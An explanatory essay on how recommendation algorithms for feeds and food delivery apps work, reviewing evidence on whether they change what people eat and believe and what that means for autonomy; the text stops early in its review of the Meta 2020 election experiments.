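# Do recommendation algorithms shape what people eat and believe, and can people in such a world be autonomous?

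## What are recommendation algorithms, and what is in dispute?

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to them. Recommenders arrange the videos on TikTok and YouTube, the posts on Facebook and X, the songs on Spotify and the restaurants on food delivery apps. People choose mostly among what they see, so critics argue that recommenders steer what users eat and believe and weaken their control over their own lives. Many lawmakers are worried too. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms across 35 US states in 2023 and 2024. Sceptics answer that families, friends and customs have always shaped diet and belief, and that recommenders are not a new kind of influence.

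Ruth, an invented user, has promised herself to eat less fast food this month. She gets home tired and opens a delivery app. The first listing is a burger restaurant she has ordered from several times, and a lentil soup she would have liked is four screens down. She orders the burger. While she waits, she opens a video app, watches a clip of a cook pouring melted cheese over fries to the end, and finds similar clips a few swipes later. Neither app removed any options or told her anything false.

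### How a recommender builds a feed

Ruth's feed is the ordered stream of items she scrolls through. A chronological feed puts the newest item first, while an algorithmic feed sorts by prediction. Companies keep most details of their software secret, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the common design, a four-stage pipeline, from company blogs, employees' academic papers, journalism and leaked documents.

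It begins with moderation. Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them to be ranked lower later. The next step is candidate generation. A platform may hold millions of videos, too many to examine closely each time Ruth opens the app, so a quick and fairly crude model picks about 500 that might interest her. Some platforms draw these candidates mainly from accounts the user follows. X (2026), which has published code for its "For You" feed, combines posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers.

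Ranking then scores each candidate and sorts the list from highest to lowest. Because it scores each item separately, the top of the list may hold ten versions of the same thing, so re-ranking adds variety. TikTok (2023) states that its feed generally avoids showing two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound. Ruth may therefore get the cheese fries, then a dog on a skateboard, then cheese fries from another creator. This variety often helps the company too, since people may watch a monotonous feed for an evening but get bored of it within a month.

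The predictions behind the ranking are based on signals, which are data about the user, the item and the situation. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) lists the signals that TikTok uses, including likes, comments, shares, follows, watch time, replays, pauses, swipe speed, sound settings, searches, language and location. Its review of the research suggests that the feed may respond more to watch time than to likes, and TikTok itself names finishing a longer video as a strong indicator of interest. Ruth can therefore change her feed by watching some videos for longer than others, without pressing a button.

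Moehring and colleagues classify the signals users give partly by how much thought goes into them. Liking a video after two seconds is impulsive, while filling in a survey or setting a topic filter is deliberate. They expect feeds that rely on deliberate signals to match users' aspirations better.

Delivery apps predict what users will order rather than what they will watch. According to the February 2026 version of its *Other Policies*, Deliveroo ranks restaurants mainly by how likely the user is to order from each one. The main criteria include order history, time of day, distance, ratings and promotions, while revenue and cost are secondary. Deliveroo tells restaurants that customers who always order healthy food will see healthier menus at the top, so Ruth, who has been ordering burgers, will not see them there.

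### A score for two videos

Thorburn and colleagues illustrate the ranking stage with a simplified formula, which Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr is a predicted probability, and dwell time is how long the user will stay on the item. The first four terms measure engagement, meaning responses a platform can count. The last three penalize items the platform would prefer not to spread.

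Suppose two food videos have reached the ranking stage for Ruth. One shows how to cook a lentil stew, and the other is titled "You won't BELIEVE what's inside this burger". All the predictions below are invented. The formula doesn't specify a unit for dwell time, so the calculation assumes minutes.

| Term | Weight | Stew: prediction | Stew: points | Burger: prediction | Burger: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
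| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dwell time (minutes) | 4 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 6.00 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.40 | −4.00 |
| **Score** | | | **1.03** | | **2.34** |

The burger ranks higher, although Ruth is half as likely to like it and the clickbait penalty subtracts four points from its score. Ninety seconds of predicted attention add six. The penalty would reverse the order only if the platform's classifier estimated the chance of clickbait at more than about 53%.

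The result also depends on the unit used to measure dwell time. In seconds, dwell time would add 360 points to the burger's score, more than any penalty in the formula could offset. In hours, it would add a tenth of a point, and the stew would easily outscore the burger. Engineers at the company make such choices when they set the weights, and users don't see them.

Real systems use similar formulas with more terms. X's published code estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting it, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. Platform staff, several of them from Instagram, object in Lawfare that it is inaccurate to describe these systems as focused only on engagement, because they also use survey answers and the freshness of a post. Thorburn and colleagues agree that no real platform optimises solely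 for engagement. This may matter less than it seems to, because a corrective term can be too small to change what ranks first, as the example shows.

### Availability, ranking and presentation

People often use "the algorithm" to mean three different things that shaped Ruth's dinner. Availability is which options she has. A restaurant that has no contract with Deliveroo, or does not deliver to her street, is missing from the app however the others are ranked. Ranking is the order of the available options. Presentation is how the screen shows them, including the rows, labels, prompts and default settings.

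Different people control each of these. Deliveroo's software ranks restaurants, but restaurants set the categories on their own menu pages. Deliveroo adds rows such as "Order again", and a "Featured" row in which restaurants pay to appear. Wolt, another delivery company, sorts its restaurant pages by personalised ranking unless the user chooses another order, such as distance or customer rating. Ruth could have changed the order with a few taps, but defaults affect people who don't change them. TikTok's default is stronger still, because the app opens on the recommended feed with a video already playing.

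Ranking and presentation together make up what behavioural economists call choice architecture, the way someone arranges options for a chooser. *What Is a Nudge?* quotes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's definition of a nudge as a feature of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban forbids an option.

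By this definition, the burger restaurant's place at the top of Ruth's list probably counts as a nudge. The definition doesn't specify whose interests a nudge must serve, so a paid row can qualify as well as a bowl of fruit. It fits video feeds less neatly, because an item ranked low enough in a long list is effectively unavailable. The lentil stew may be number 400 among Ruth's candidates, where she could in principle reach it but in practice never will.

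### What attention shows about wanting

A recommender trained on behaviour has good evidence about what holds Ruth's attention, but it may not have evidence about what she wants. Brown imagines someone who skips one video and then spends twelve seconds on another. The recorded watch time would be the same whether the viewer enjoys such videos, found this one merely eye-catching, hated it, or was distracted by a spouse talking.

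Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. They assume that the platform aims only at its users' welfare, and ask what happens if it infers what users want from their behaviour.

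In one model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability p that impulse carries the user straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. If Ruth's reflective self has had enough, she will still watch an average of p/(1 − p) more videos that do nothing for her, which is one video when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9. A platform that assumes people do what they want would take her longer session as a sign that she is happier. That assumption is sometimes right, since some content is like salad, which people keep eating because they want it. But session length alone does not show whether a user stayed by choice or on impulse.

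Surveys suggest that the gap is real but uneven. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, and asked the users which they wanted to see. Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the most recent tweets overall, but rated its political tweets lower than the recent political ones.

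A later study of 715 American users of X, by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, found that the feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with users' professed values than posts that fitted them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Angry replies seem to be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to have an outsized effect on what the feed showed next, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The data date from autumn 2024, and X's former head of product told critics that the company has since changed how it treats replies. If so, much of the mismatch came from a setting that engineers could change.

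### Two arguments and three questions

The critics' case, which can be called the influence argument, runs as follows.

1. Recommenders select and order much of what people see when they decide what to eat or form an opinion.
2. What people see, and in what order, affects what they choose and believe.
3. Recommenders order items by predicted response, which can differ from what users want on reflection.
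4. To the extent that a person's choices follow such an ordering instead of her own reasons, she has less control over her life.
5. Therefore recommenders weaken individual agency in matters such as diet and belief.

Graff (2025) defends a similar view in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. In Graff's example, a woman sees her friends out at parties in her feed, then an advertisement for concert tickets. She buys two, and the decision may no longer really be her own. Graff thinks the same can happen to choices about consumption, lifestyle and politics. Graff is describing a risk, however, and does not hold that every purchase after an hour of scrolling is compromised. Graff also doubts that philosophers can draw a sharp line around the cases that are.

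The continuity reply grants that recommenders have influence and denies that this is news.

1. Families, friends, customs and shopkeepers have always selected and ordered the options that people see, and have shaped diet and belief by doing so.
2. People under those influences can still be in charge of their own lives.
3. The influence of a recommender is of the same kind.
4. Influences of the same kind have the same bearing on agency.
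5. Therefore recommenders do not weaken agency in any new way.

Writers tend to offer parts of this reply without defending the whole. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, in *Choice Architecture*, imagine a director of school food services who finds that children eat more of whatever stands at eye level or at either end of the line. Their point is that someone must put the dishes in some order, and any order influences what children choose. Brown accepts that other people's recommendations, from friends' advice to guidebooks, help to make us who we are, and thinks it rational to rely on them. But Brown rejects the comfortable conclusion, because today's recommenders work from behaviour that is a poor guide to what users want on reflection. TikTok describes its feed as powered by the user's feedback, so that Ruth is looking at the results of her own taste. This defence challenges the influence argument's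 third premise, but the evidence on attention and wanting counts partly against it.

A more radical reply is that nobody was ever an independent chooser, so recommenders have no independence to weaken. This conflicts with the continuity reply, which is true only if people raised in families and customs are in charge of their lives. Someone who wants to dismiss the critics therefore can't consistently use both replies.

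Three questions are in dispute, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is how large the influence of recommendation algorithms is, if it exists at all. Experiments on diet and belief bear on this, but those on belief disagree. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed moved political opinion in a conservative direction, while earlier tests on Meta's platforms had found no political effect. The second question is whether this influence differs from older ones in some way that matters, or only in speed and reach. The third is what it implies for agency and responsibility.

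The size of an influence is not enough to show whether it undermines a person's autonomy. Ruth's sister might change Ruth's diet more in one phone call than the app does in a year, and few people would think Ruth less in charge of her life for having listened. A small push against her own resolution every evening might be worse. Much depends on how one understands personal autonomy, which is roughly governing one's own life by motives and reasons that count as one's own. Responsibility is a further question. Graff likens the companies' fault to negligence, in which someone runs a predictable risk that they could have avoided. The companies could be at fault in this way even if Ruth is responsible for the burger because she pressed the button.

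## Do recommendation algorithms change what people eat?

An app can influence Ruth's dinner through which restaurants are available, how it ranks them and how it presents them. The research on all three varies in quality. The best experiments test presentation, and a large study of delivery orders in Beijing covers availability. Ranking is the part the recommender itself does. Delivery companies routinely test it on their customers, but the results they publish are mostly about orders and sales.

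### A ramen menu on Deliveroo

Between June and December 2025, researchers at the British innovation foundation Nesta tested three changes to the Deliveroo menu of Maki & Ramen, a chain of sushi and noodle restaurants. They made lower-calorie rice noodles the default in every ramen dish, though customers could swap them back. They added a prompt to some ramen dishes offering miso broth instead of the usual one, with a stated saving of 650 calories. They also moved popular lower-calorie dishes to the top of each menu category.

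Deliveroo's live platform did not allow the researchers to randomise individual customers, so they used a stepped-wedge cluster design. Every cluster (here, a group of restaurants or their customers) starts with the old menu and switches to the new one on a randomly chosen date, until all have switched. Researchers can then compare clusters that have switched with those that have not, and each cluster with its own past. This helps separate the menu's effect from the season's, since people may want a different ramen in November than in June.

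*Leveraging choice architecture to promote healthier online food choices*, by Valencia-Torres, Panayotidis and colleagues, reports that over the 24 weeks the new menu cut the average ramen dish by 47.3 kcal, or 5%, and the average order by 82 kcal, or 4.7%. Restaurant revenue did not change significantly. The percentages imply that a typical ramen dish had about 950 kcal before the change and a typical order about 1,750 kcal, which may often have fed two people. The researchers' summary gives no confidence intervals, so the precision of these estimates is hard to judge.

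Part of the effect is mechanical. *Healthy Choices in Online Delivery Apps*, the project page of SALIENT, the British programme of food trials that includes this one, points out that the new default would reduce calories even if customers' preferences stayed the same. A chicken ramen with rice noodles has fewer calories than the same ramen with regular noodles, so a customer who doesn't notice the change still gets fewer calories.

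The trial also can't show which of the three changes caused the effect. If one ramen customer in fourteen accepted the miso broth and saved the full 650 kcal, the average would fall by about 46 kcal even if nobody paid attention to the order of the menu. The noodles could instead account for much of the effect. So the trial is good evidence that presentation changes what people order, but weak evidence about the effect of menu order, which is the change closest to what a recommender does. The new menu order was also the same for everybody, while Ruth's list of restaurants is arranged for her.

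SALIENT's page says customers might compensate by adding something rich elsewhere in the order. There is little sign of this, since the whole order shrank by more than the single dish did. Customers may still have compensated later in the evening or the next day, which order data can't show. The researchers say their changes preserve autonomy because every dish stayed on the menu, but whether that is enough depends on what autonomy requires.

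### Reordering a simulated app

Earlier experiments come closer to isolating the effect of order. They used Take a BITe, an imitation delivery app. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, built it to resemble Deliveroo and its competitors. Three randomised trials tested 14 changes to the app on a total of 23,783 British adults, who were asked to pick a meal for themselves. The European Association for the Study of Obesity's *ECO2023 NEWSLETTER* (2023) reports calorie reductions of between 2 and 15%.

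One of the three trials changed only the order of restaurants and dishes. Bianchi, Luick and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of 9,003 people in an app with 21 invented restaurants and 570 items, each in three portion sizes. The control group saw restaurants and dishes in random order and chose baskets averaging 1,382 kcal. Four other groups each saw a different ordering that put lower-calorie options first. The table gives each group's difference from the control group, with a 95% confidence interval. If the trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

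| What the app listed first | Change in kcal per basket | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-calorie dishes within each menu | −88 | −130 to −45 |
| Restaurants with lower-calorie main courses | −161 | −201 to −121 |
| Both | −209 | −248 to −168 |
| Both, sorted by calories relative to price | −117 | −158 to −74 |

Reordering the restaurants had a larger effect than reordering the dishes, probably because the choice of restaurant largely determines what a person can order. Ruth's app does most of its sorting on the first screen, where she chooses a restaurant. Sorting restaurants by calories had a 199 kcal larger effect on people using phones than on people using desktop computers. The effect was also 133 kcal larger for people who used delivery apps more than once a week than for those who used them less than once a week.

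These effects would probably be smaller in real life, because participants had no budget, paid nothing and received no food. Bianchi and colleagues note that earlier experiments on food labels and supermarket layouts found larger effects online than in real purchases, although usually in the same direction. The study also used a random order for comparison, which is not how real delivery apps sort their lists. Reordering might have a larger or smaller effect in an app that already puts popular restaurants first, depending on what is popular.

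The effect seems to persist when choices have real stakes. *Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps* describes a trial with 4,008 participants on another imitation app, with incentives that gave people a reason to choose what they really wanted. To reduce the carbon footprint of meals, the researchers tried a tax on meat, a carbon label, and a menu that listed the lowest-carbon restaurants and dishes first. Only the reordered menu worked, cutting the average footprint by 12%. The meals people chose from it also had fewer calories and better nutritional value, and people reported being more satisfied with them. So not every influence on choice pulls people away from what they want. However, satisfaction with a choice in an experiment is a limited measure, and it doesn't show what people would have thought a month later.

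The other two Take a BITe trials did not change the order in which options appeared. In the first, with 6,000 people, pre-selecting the small portion cut the average purchase by 78 kcal. Also calling the small portion "regular" and adding an extra-small one brought the reduction to 177 kcal. The second, by Luick, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), tested seven calorie label designs on 8,780 people. Five of them reduced calories, by 60 to 110 kcal. The "2%" at the bottom of EASO's range comes from one of the other two labels. Its estimated effect was −33 kcal, but the confidence interval ran from −88 to +24, which includes zero, so the result is not evidence that the label had an effect. The trial also found no evidence that any label had an effect among participants who were overweight or obese.

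In these simulations, telling people how many calories a dish contained had less effect than moving it up the list. This fits the critics' view that order matters a good deal, but it also shows that anyone who controls the app could use order to steer people toward either higher-calorie or lower-calorie dishes.

Companies have a financial reason not to use recommendation algorithms to promote healthier eating. Nesta reports that the portion changes cut the average basket by £1.18 to £2.79, and calls this an important limitation for platforms and restaurants. Sorting dishes only by calories also lowered spending. Sorting by calories relative to price, which favours low-calorie but expensive dishes, raised spending and achieved about half of the largest calorie reduction. That may explain why the Maki & Ramen study ranked dishes by a score that combined health with revenue.

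### Which restaurants deliver to the door

A delivery app can only rank restaurants that deliver to the user's address. Public health researchers call a neighbourhood with an excess of unhealthy food outlets a food swamp. In *Cyber Food Swamps*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) asked whether delivery apps create the same thing online. They obtained order records from one of China's largest delivery platforms and divided Beijing into areas of roughly 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres. For each area, they calculated the share of restaurants delivering there that the platform classed as fast food and snacks, western fast food, or fried food.

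They then took 91,879 users who had made at least 20 orders, and 3.86 million of their orders from 2017 and 2018, and fitted a logistic regression. This is a standard method for estimating how several factors change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether an order went to a fast food restaurant. In simplified form, their equation is

log-odds of a fast food order = constant + month + 3.227 × (user's past share) + 1.987 × (local share)

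The past share is the proportion of the user's orders in the previous six months that were fast food. The local share is the proportion of restaurants within range that sell fast food. Both run from 0 to 1. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 28% means odds of 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.

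If the past share rises by ten percentage points, the odds of ordering fast food are multiplied by e to the power 0.3227, or 1.38. The same rise in the local share multiplies the odds by e to the power 0.1987, or 1.22. The first exponent is about 1.6 times the second, so people's own habits are a stronger predictor, point for point, than their surroundings, but surroundings still have a clear association with what they order.

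The paper's abstract overstates this by reporting a 22% rise in the *probability* of ordering fast food, when the 22% is a rise in the odds. About 28% of all orders in the sample were fast food, and raising the odds by 22% from there gives a probability of about 32%, an increase of around four percentage points. A ten-point change in the local share of fast-food restaurants is also large. In the average area of Beijing, about 21% of the restaurants within range sold fast food, so ten more points would increase that share by nearly half.

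The association varies with age and income. For users over 40, the same ten-point change was associated with only 7.7% higher odds. Users under 25 and those on low incomes were more sensitive to their surroundings, and their choices were less closely related to their past orders.

This method can't fully separate habit from surroundings. A person who has lived for years among fried chicken shops will have ordered a lot of fried chicken, so the coefficient on past orders probably includes some earlier influence of place. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who like fast food may choose to live or work where it is plentiful, and six months of orders won't fully capture that preference.

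For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also looked at people who moved. They found 1,892 users whose orders shifted from one part of Beijing to another in 2018, by an average of nearly 12 kilometres. Of these, 208 went from an area where less than a fifth of the restaurants were fast food to one where more than a fifth were, and 246 went the opposite way. The rest moved between areas of the same type and served as comparison groups. The researchers used these groups to predict what the other movers would have ordered if their type of area had not changed.

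| Change of surroundings | Fast food orders, 2018 | Fast food orders, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| From less fast food to more | +1.6% | +0.2% |
| From more fast food to less | −7.6% | −9.6% |

People who moved away from fast food ordered noticeably less of it, but people who moved towards it ordered hardly any more. This is hard to explain if people simply eat whatever is on offer. Perhaps many people order fast food because there is little else nearby and eat differently when they can, while people who are used to other food look for it wherever they are.

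The evidence is too weak to support much of that interpretation. The 2024 figures come from only 502 movers. The researchers plot 50% intervals around their predictions instead of the usual 95%, and a 50% interval misses the true value half the time. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval would be nearly three times as wide. People also don't move at random. Someone who moves for a better-paid job gets a new list of restaurants, but also a higher income and new neighbours and colleagues, whose eating may influence theirs.

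Delivery also has not made the choice of restaurants in Beijing less healthy on average. People could order from about three times as many restaurants as they could find within a kilometre, and the proportion of fast food was slightly lower online (21.2%) than nearby (22.1%). But delivery did enlarge the areas where fast food is most concentrated. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether delivery makes food swamps better or worse.

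The study's main limitation is that it measures which restaurants are within range but not how the app ranks them. Two neighbours have the same local share even if the app shows one mostly burgers and the other mostly noodle soup. Zhang and colleagues suggest that younger and poorer users may be more susceptible to the platform's recommender, and that platforms could offset food swamps by recommending healthier restaurants. Both are reasonable guesses, but their data don't include what the recommender showed anyone.

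### What live recommenders change

Delivery companies do have such data, and they run A/B tests on their recommenders, giving a random group of users a new version of a feature while the rest keep the old one. iFood, the largest delivery platform in Latin America, ran a series of these tests on 5 to 10% of its users. *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (Granado, Oliveira et al., 2025) describes a recommender that decides which themed collections, such as "Japanese Food" or "Free Delivery", appear on a user's home screen. The recommender represents each user by up to three kinds of item they bought before at that time of day, because people who eat pizza at dinner don't necessarily want it for breakfast.

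When the engineers first trained the model, it sometimes gave a collection a lower score for being more like the user's past orders. They treated this as an error and added constraints to prevent it. The constraints make commercial sense, but they are also why someone like Ruth, who wants to change her habits, gets little help from such a system.

The personalised version raised the rate at which users ordered from the cards on the home screen by 97%, compared with showing everyone the most popular collections. The share of app users who placed any order rose by only 1.4%, and in a final test the total number of orders rose by 0.4%. So most of the orders that came through the new cards were probably ones people would have placed anyway, in another part of the app.

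A test on another delivery platform does show people ordering from different restaurants. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) reports on a new ranking system that the company's engineers designed partly to encourage customers to try unfamiliar places. They gave it to a random half of the platform's users in its ten largest countries for two weeks. The rate at which people ordered from a store for the first time rose by 5.5%, while the overall order rate rose by 0.16%. A recommender can therefore move people slightly out of their habits when engineers design it to do so.

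*T-REX* (2026) describes a grocery recommender at Amazon that predicts which categories of product a customer will want next. The paper reports more clicks and significantly higher sales among the groups of customers randomly assigned to see the system's recommendations. A further statistical analysis suggested that the gains lasted.

Ranking influences where people order and what they buy. But these tests measured clicks, orders, sales and first visits, which don't show whether people's meals were healthier. There appears to be no published field experiment that randomises a live food recommender and measures the nutritional quality of what its users then buy or eat, though a company could easily have run one privately.

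Ruth's question about her own app has no direct answer in the published evidence, but an experiment to answer it would not be difficult. iFood already shows a randomly chosen pair of collections in 0.5% of its recommendations to get unbiased training data. Anyone who could match those records with the calories in each dish could estimate how much the choice of collection changes what people order.

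### Popular recipes and well-meant boosts

Recipe sites provide another reason to suspect that ranking works against healthy eating. A recipe with many clicks gives a recommender more evidence to learn from, and a high position gets it more clicks. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, explains that the usual offline tests, which check a system against past behaviour, also tend to reward it for suggesting popular items. This popularity bias is bad for diet if popular recipes are unhealthy, and *Eating Healthier* (2020) notes that many highly rated online recipes are unhealthy.

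Popularity bias alone doesn't show that recommenders change what people eat. Popularity may partly reflect quality, and the primer mentions research on whether the bias might be harmless or even useful. People also rate and save recipes they never cook. Personalisation may weaken the bias too, since iFood's recommender replaced a list of the most popular collections. But when iFood's engineers later added a measure of a collection's general popularity to their model, orders from the cards rose by another 11.5%, so a company that wants more sales has a reason to keep some of the bias.

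Some researchers propose including health in the ranking itself. *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to suggest swaps, such as whole grains for refined ones. The researchers tested it by modifying the diet records of 2,416 people in line with its advice. They scored the diets with the Healthy Eating Index, which measures how well a diet follows US dietary guidelines, and the proportion scoring above 50 rose from 45% to 61%. The effect on real diets would depend on how many people followed the advice.

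People do not always respond to well-meant recommendations as intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment, unrelated to food, in which a large short-video platform tried to get its users to sleep more. Between one and five in the morning, the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boosting ended.

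Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. In their account, the campaign showed these users some, they watched, and the system responded by recommending more. The randomisation shows that the campaign caused the increase, but this explanation of how it did so is less certain.

This is one of the few live experiments that change ranking and track what happens to the feed afterwards. It also suggests that boosting healthy cooking clips might not improve diets. Ruth might watch one because she likes the cook, and then be shown several of the same cook's dessert clips. Nobody knows how often that would happen.

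### Diet videos and eating disorders

The most detailed evidence on feeds and food concerns people with eating disorders. For *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) collected TikTok data donated by 42 people with eating disorders, three quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people. They analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered to these 91 people over a month, using lists of hashtags to sort them.

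*How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, an essay by a psychotherapist, quotes the results. TikTok delivered 146% more appearance-oriented videos, 142% more exercise videos and 335% more dieting videos to users with eating disorders than to the healthy group. It also delivered 4,343% more "toxic" videos, which promote eating disorders. That is roughly 44 times as many, but the ratio alone doesn't show how common such videos were in either group. Users whose feeds leaned more towards these four kinds of video had more severe symptoms.

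The two groups differed much less in which videos they liked. In their 2026 review, Griffiths and colleagues write that people with eating disorders were slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos and much more likely to receive them. They take this as a sign of a feedback loop, in which lingering on a dieting video is enough to bring more of them. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, so the difference was in which videos they were shown.

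Young people who have had eating disorders describe something similar. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 of them in the UK, aged 18 to 25, and includes a theme named "View One, See More". One participant said she would watch a video that she knew she shouldn't, then get more and more of them, and that telling the app she was not interested seemed to do little. These accounts show how a feed can feel to someone who is already vulnerable, but they can't show how common the experience is, because the study recruited participants partly through eating disorder charities.

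Feeds can also show content that promotes eating disorders to people seeking help to recover. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined 250 TikTok posts with hashtags about eating disorder recovery. Half contained elements that promote disordered eating, such as weight comparisons and messages idealising thinness. The study also examined the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders. Those who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting the disorders, with a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for how much they used TikTok. People who saw more recovery content were not measurably better or worse off, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Feeds can help too. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports on interviews with 31 British adults, in which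 people described finding support and recovery content on the same platforms that steered them towards harmful diet videos.

None of this proves that the feed makes anyone ill. A person with anorexia may look for diet videos, or watch them to the end, because of the illness. The recommender would then fill her feed with them even if they had no effect on her. *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) reports that people who engaged more with such videos were shown more of them and had more symptoms, but the symptoms may have led to the engagement. In a study that followed 252 female students over nine weeks, those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive diets. This suggests that at least part of the influence runs from the person to the feed, though the two could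 also reinforce each other.

Experiments can settle the direction of causation, at least over a few minutes. In *#ForYou?*, Madison Blackburn and Rachel Hogg found that less than ten minutes of pro-anorexia TikTok videos made young women less satisfied with their bodies and more attached to thinness as an ideal. *TikToks—even neutral ones—harm women's body image* (2024) reported a weaker harmful effect from neutral videos, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to diet content. *Risk of Instagram dieting trends on eating behaviour and body satisfaction* (2024), however, found that a single exposure to posts about "clean eating" or what people eat in a day did not change body satisfaction scores, but suggested that it might encourage disordered eating, especially in younger women.

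These experiments test the effect of certain videos, which the researchers usually choose. To test the recommender, researchers would need to give some people a personalised feed and others a different one, then compare the two groups. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues call for experiments that come closer to real feeds.

Little good evidence covers longer periods. One study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no significant link in either direction between their TikTok use and their body image. The sample was too small to reliably detect changes within each girl, so the study can't rule out an effect. The nine-week study of students used a method that doesn't separate differences between people from changes in the same person. Results from meta-analyses also conflict. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of research on TikTok and eating disorders, cites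 one in which idealised bodies did more harm in TikTok videos than in Instagram photos. Another found no significant association between short-video use and body image.

The two may be compatible, since the first is about a particular kind of content and the second about use in general. If so, the average user's feed may do little harm while a minority of users get a harmful one, and averages would be a poor guide to that minority's risk. This reading is plausible, but the longitudinal studies that could confirm it do not yet exist.

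These studies also provide limited evidence about diet, because most measure body image, symptoms or on-screen content, and few measure what people ate.

### From one order to a diet

An 82 kcal reduction in an order is real but small, and its effect on a person's diet depends on how often they order. About half the participants in the calorie label trial used delivery apps at least once a week. Someone who orders once a week, eats the whole order alone and changes nothing else would eat about 12 kcal less a day, or 0.6% of the 2,000 kcal an adult needs. Someone who orders three times a week would eat about 35 kcal less a day. The largest effect in the simulated app, 209 kcal, would come to about 30 kcal a day for someone who orders weekly.

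Small effects can add up across millions of customers, which is the public health argument for such changes, but they can also disappear. Someone who eats a lighter ramen may be hungrier at breakfast. Regular customers may learn to swap the noodles back, or they may get used to the new ones, as SALIENT's researchers hope. The Deliveroo trial ran for 24 weeks but tracked only the contents of orders, not the rest of anyone's diet. In the simulated trials, each person chose a single meal.

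People who often use takeaway apps are more likely to be overweight, according to both SALIENT's page and the trial's summary. This association does not show that the apps cause weight gain, since long working hours could lead to both frequent takeaways and weight gain. Even if the apps were the cause, the reason might be the convenience of delivery rather than the order in which the apps list options.

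The evidence supports the claim that presentation can change a single order by a few per cent, and by more in a simulation. None of these trials measured lasting changes in diet or weight. For ranking, even the effect on the calories in a single order on a live app is unknown. The research therefore cannot show whether Ruth's app has changed how she eats over the past year.

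## Do recommendation algorithms change what people believe?

Researchers know more about how feeds affect political opinion than about how they affect diet, because several teams have randomly assigned real users to different feeds and then surveyed their political views. Almost all of these experiments took place in the United States, most of them close to an election. Much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from differences in what each team changed and measured.

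### The Meta experiments of 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with outside academics. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject an experiment's design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over the writing.

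The most direct test of ranking, published in 2023, appears in Guess, Malhotra and colleagues' *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months, they gave a random group of users a chronological feed while the rest kept the usual algorithmic one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in their Facebook feeds rose by more than two thirds, and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half.

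Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' political knowledge, on how far apart they were on the issues, or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

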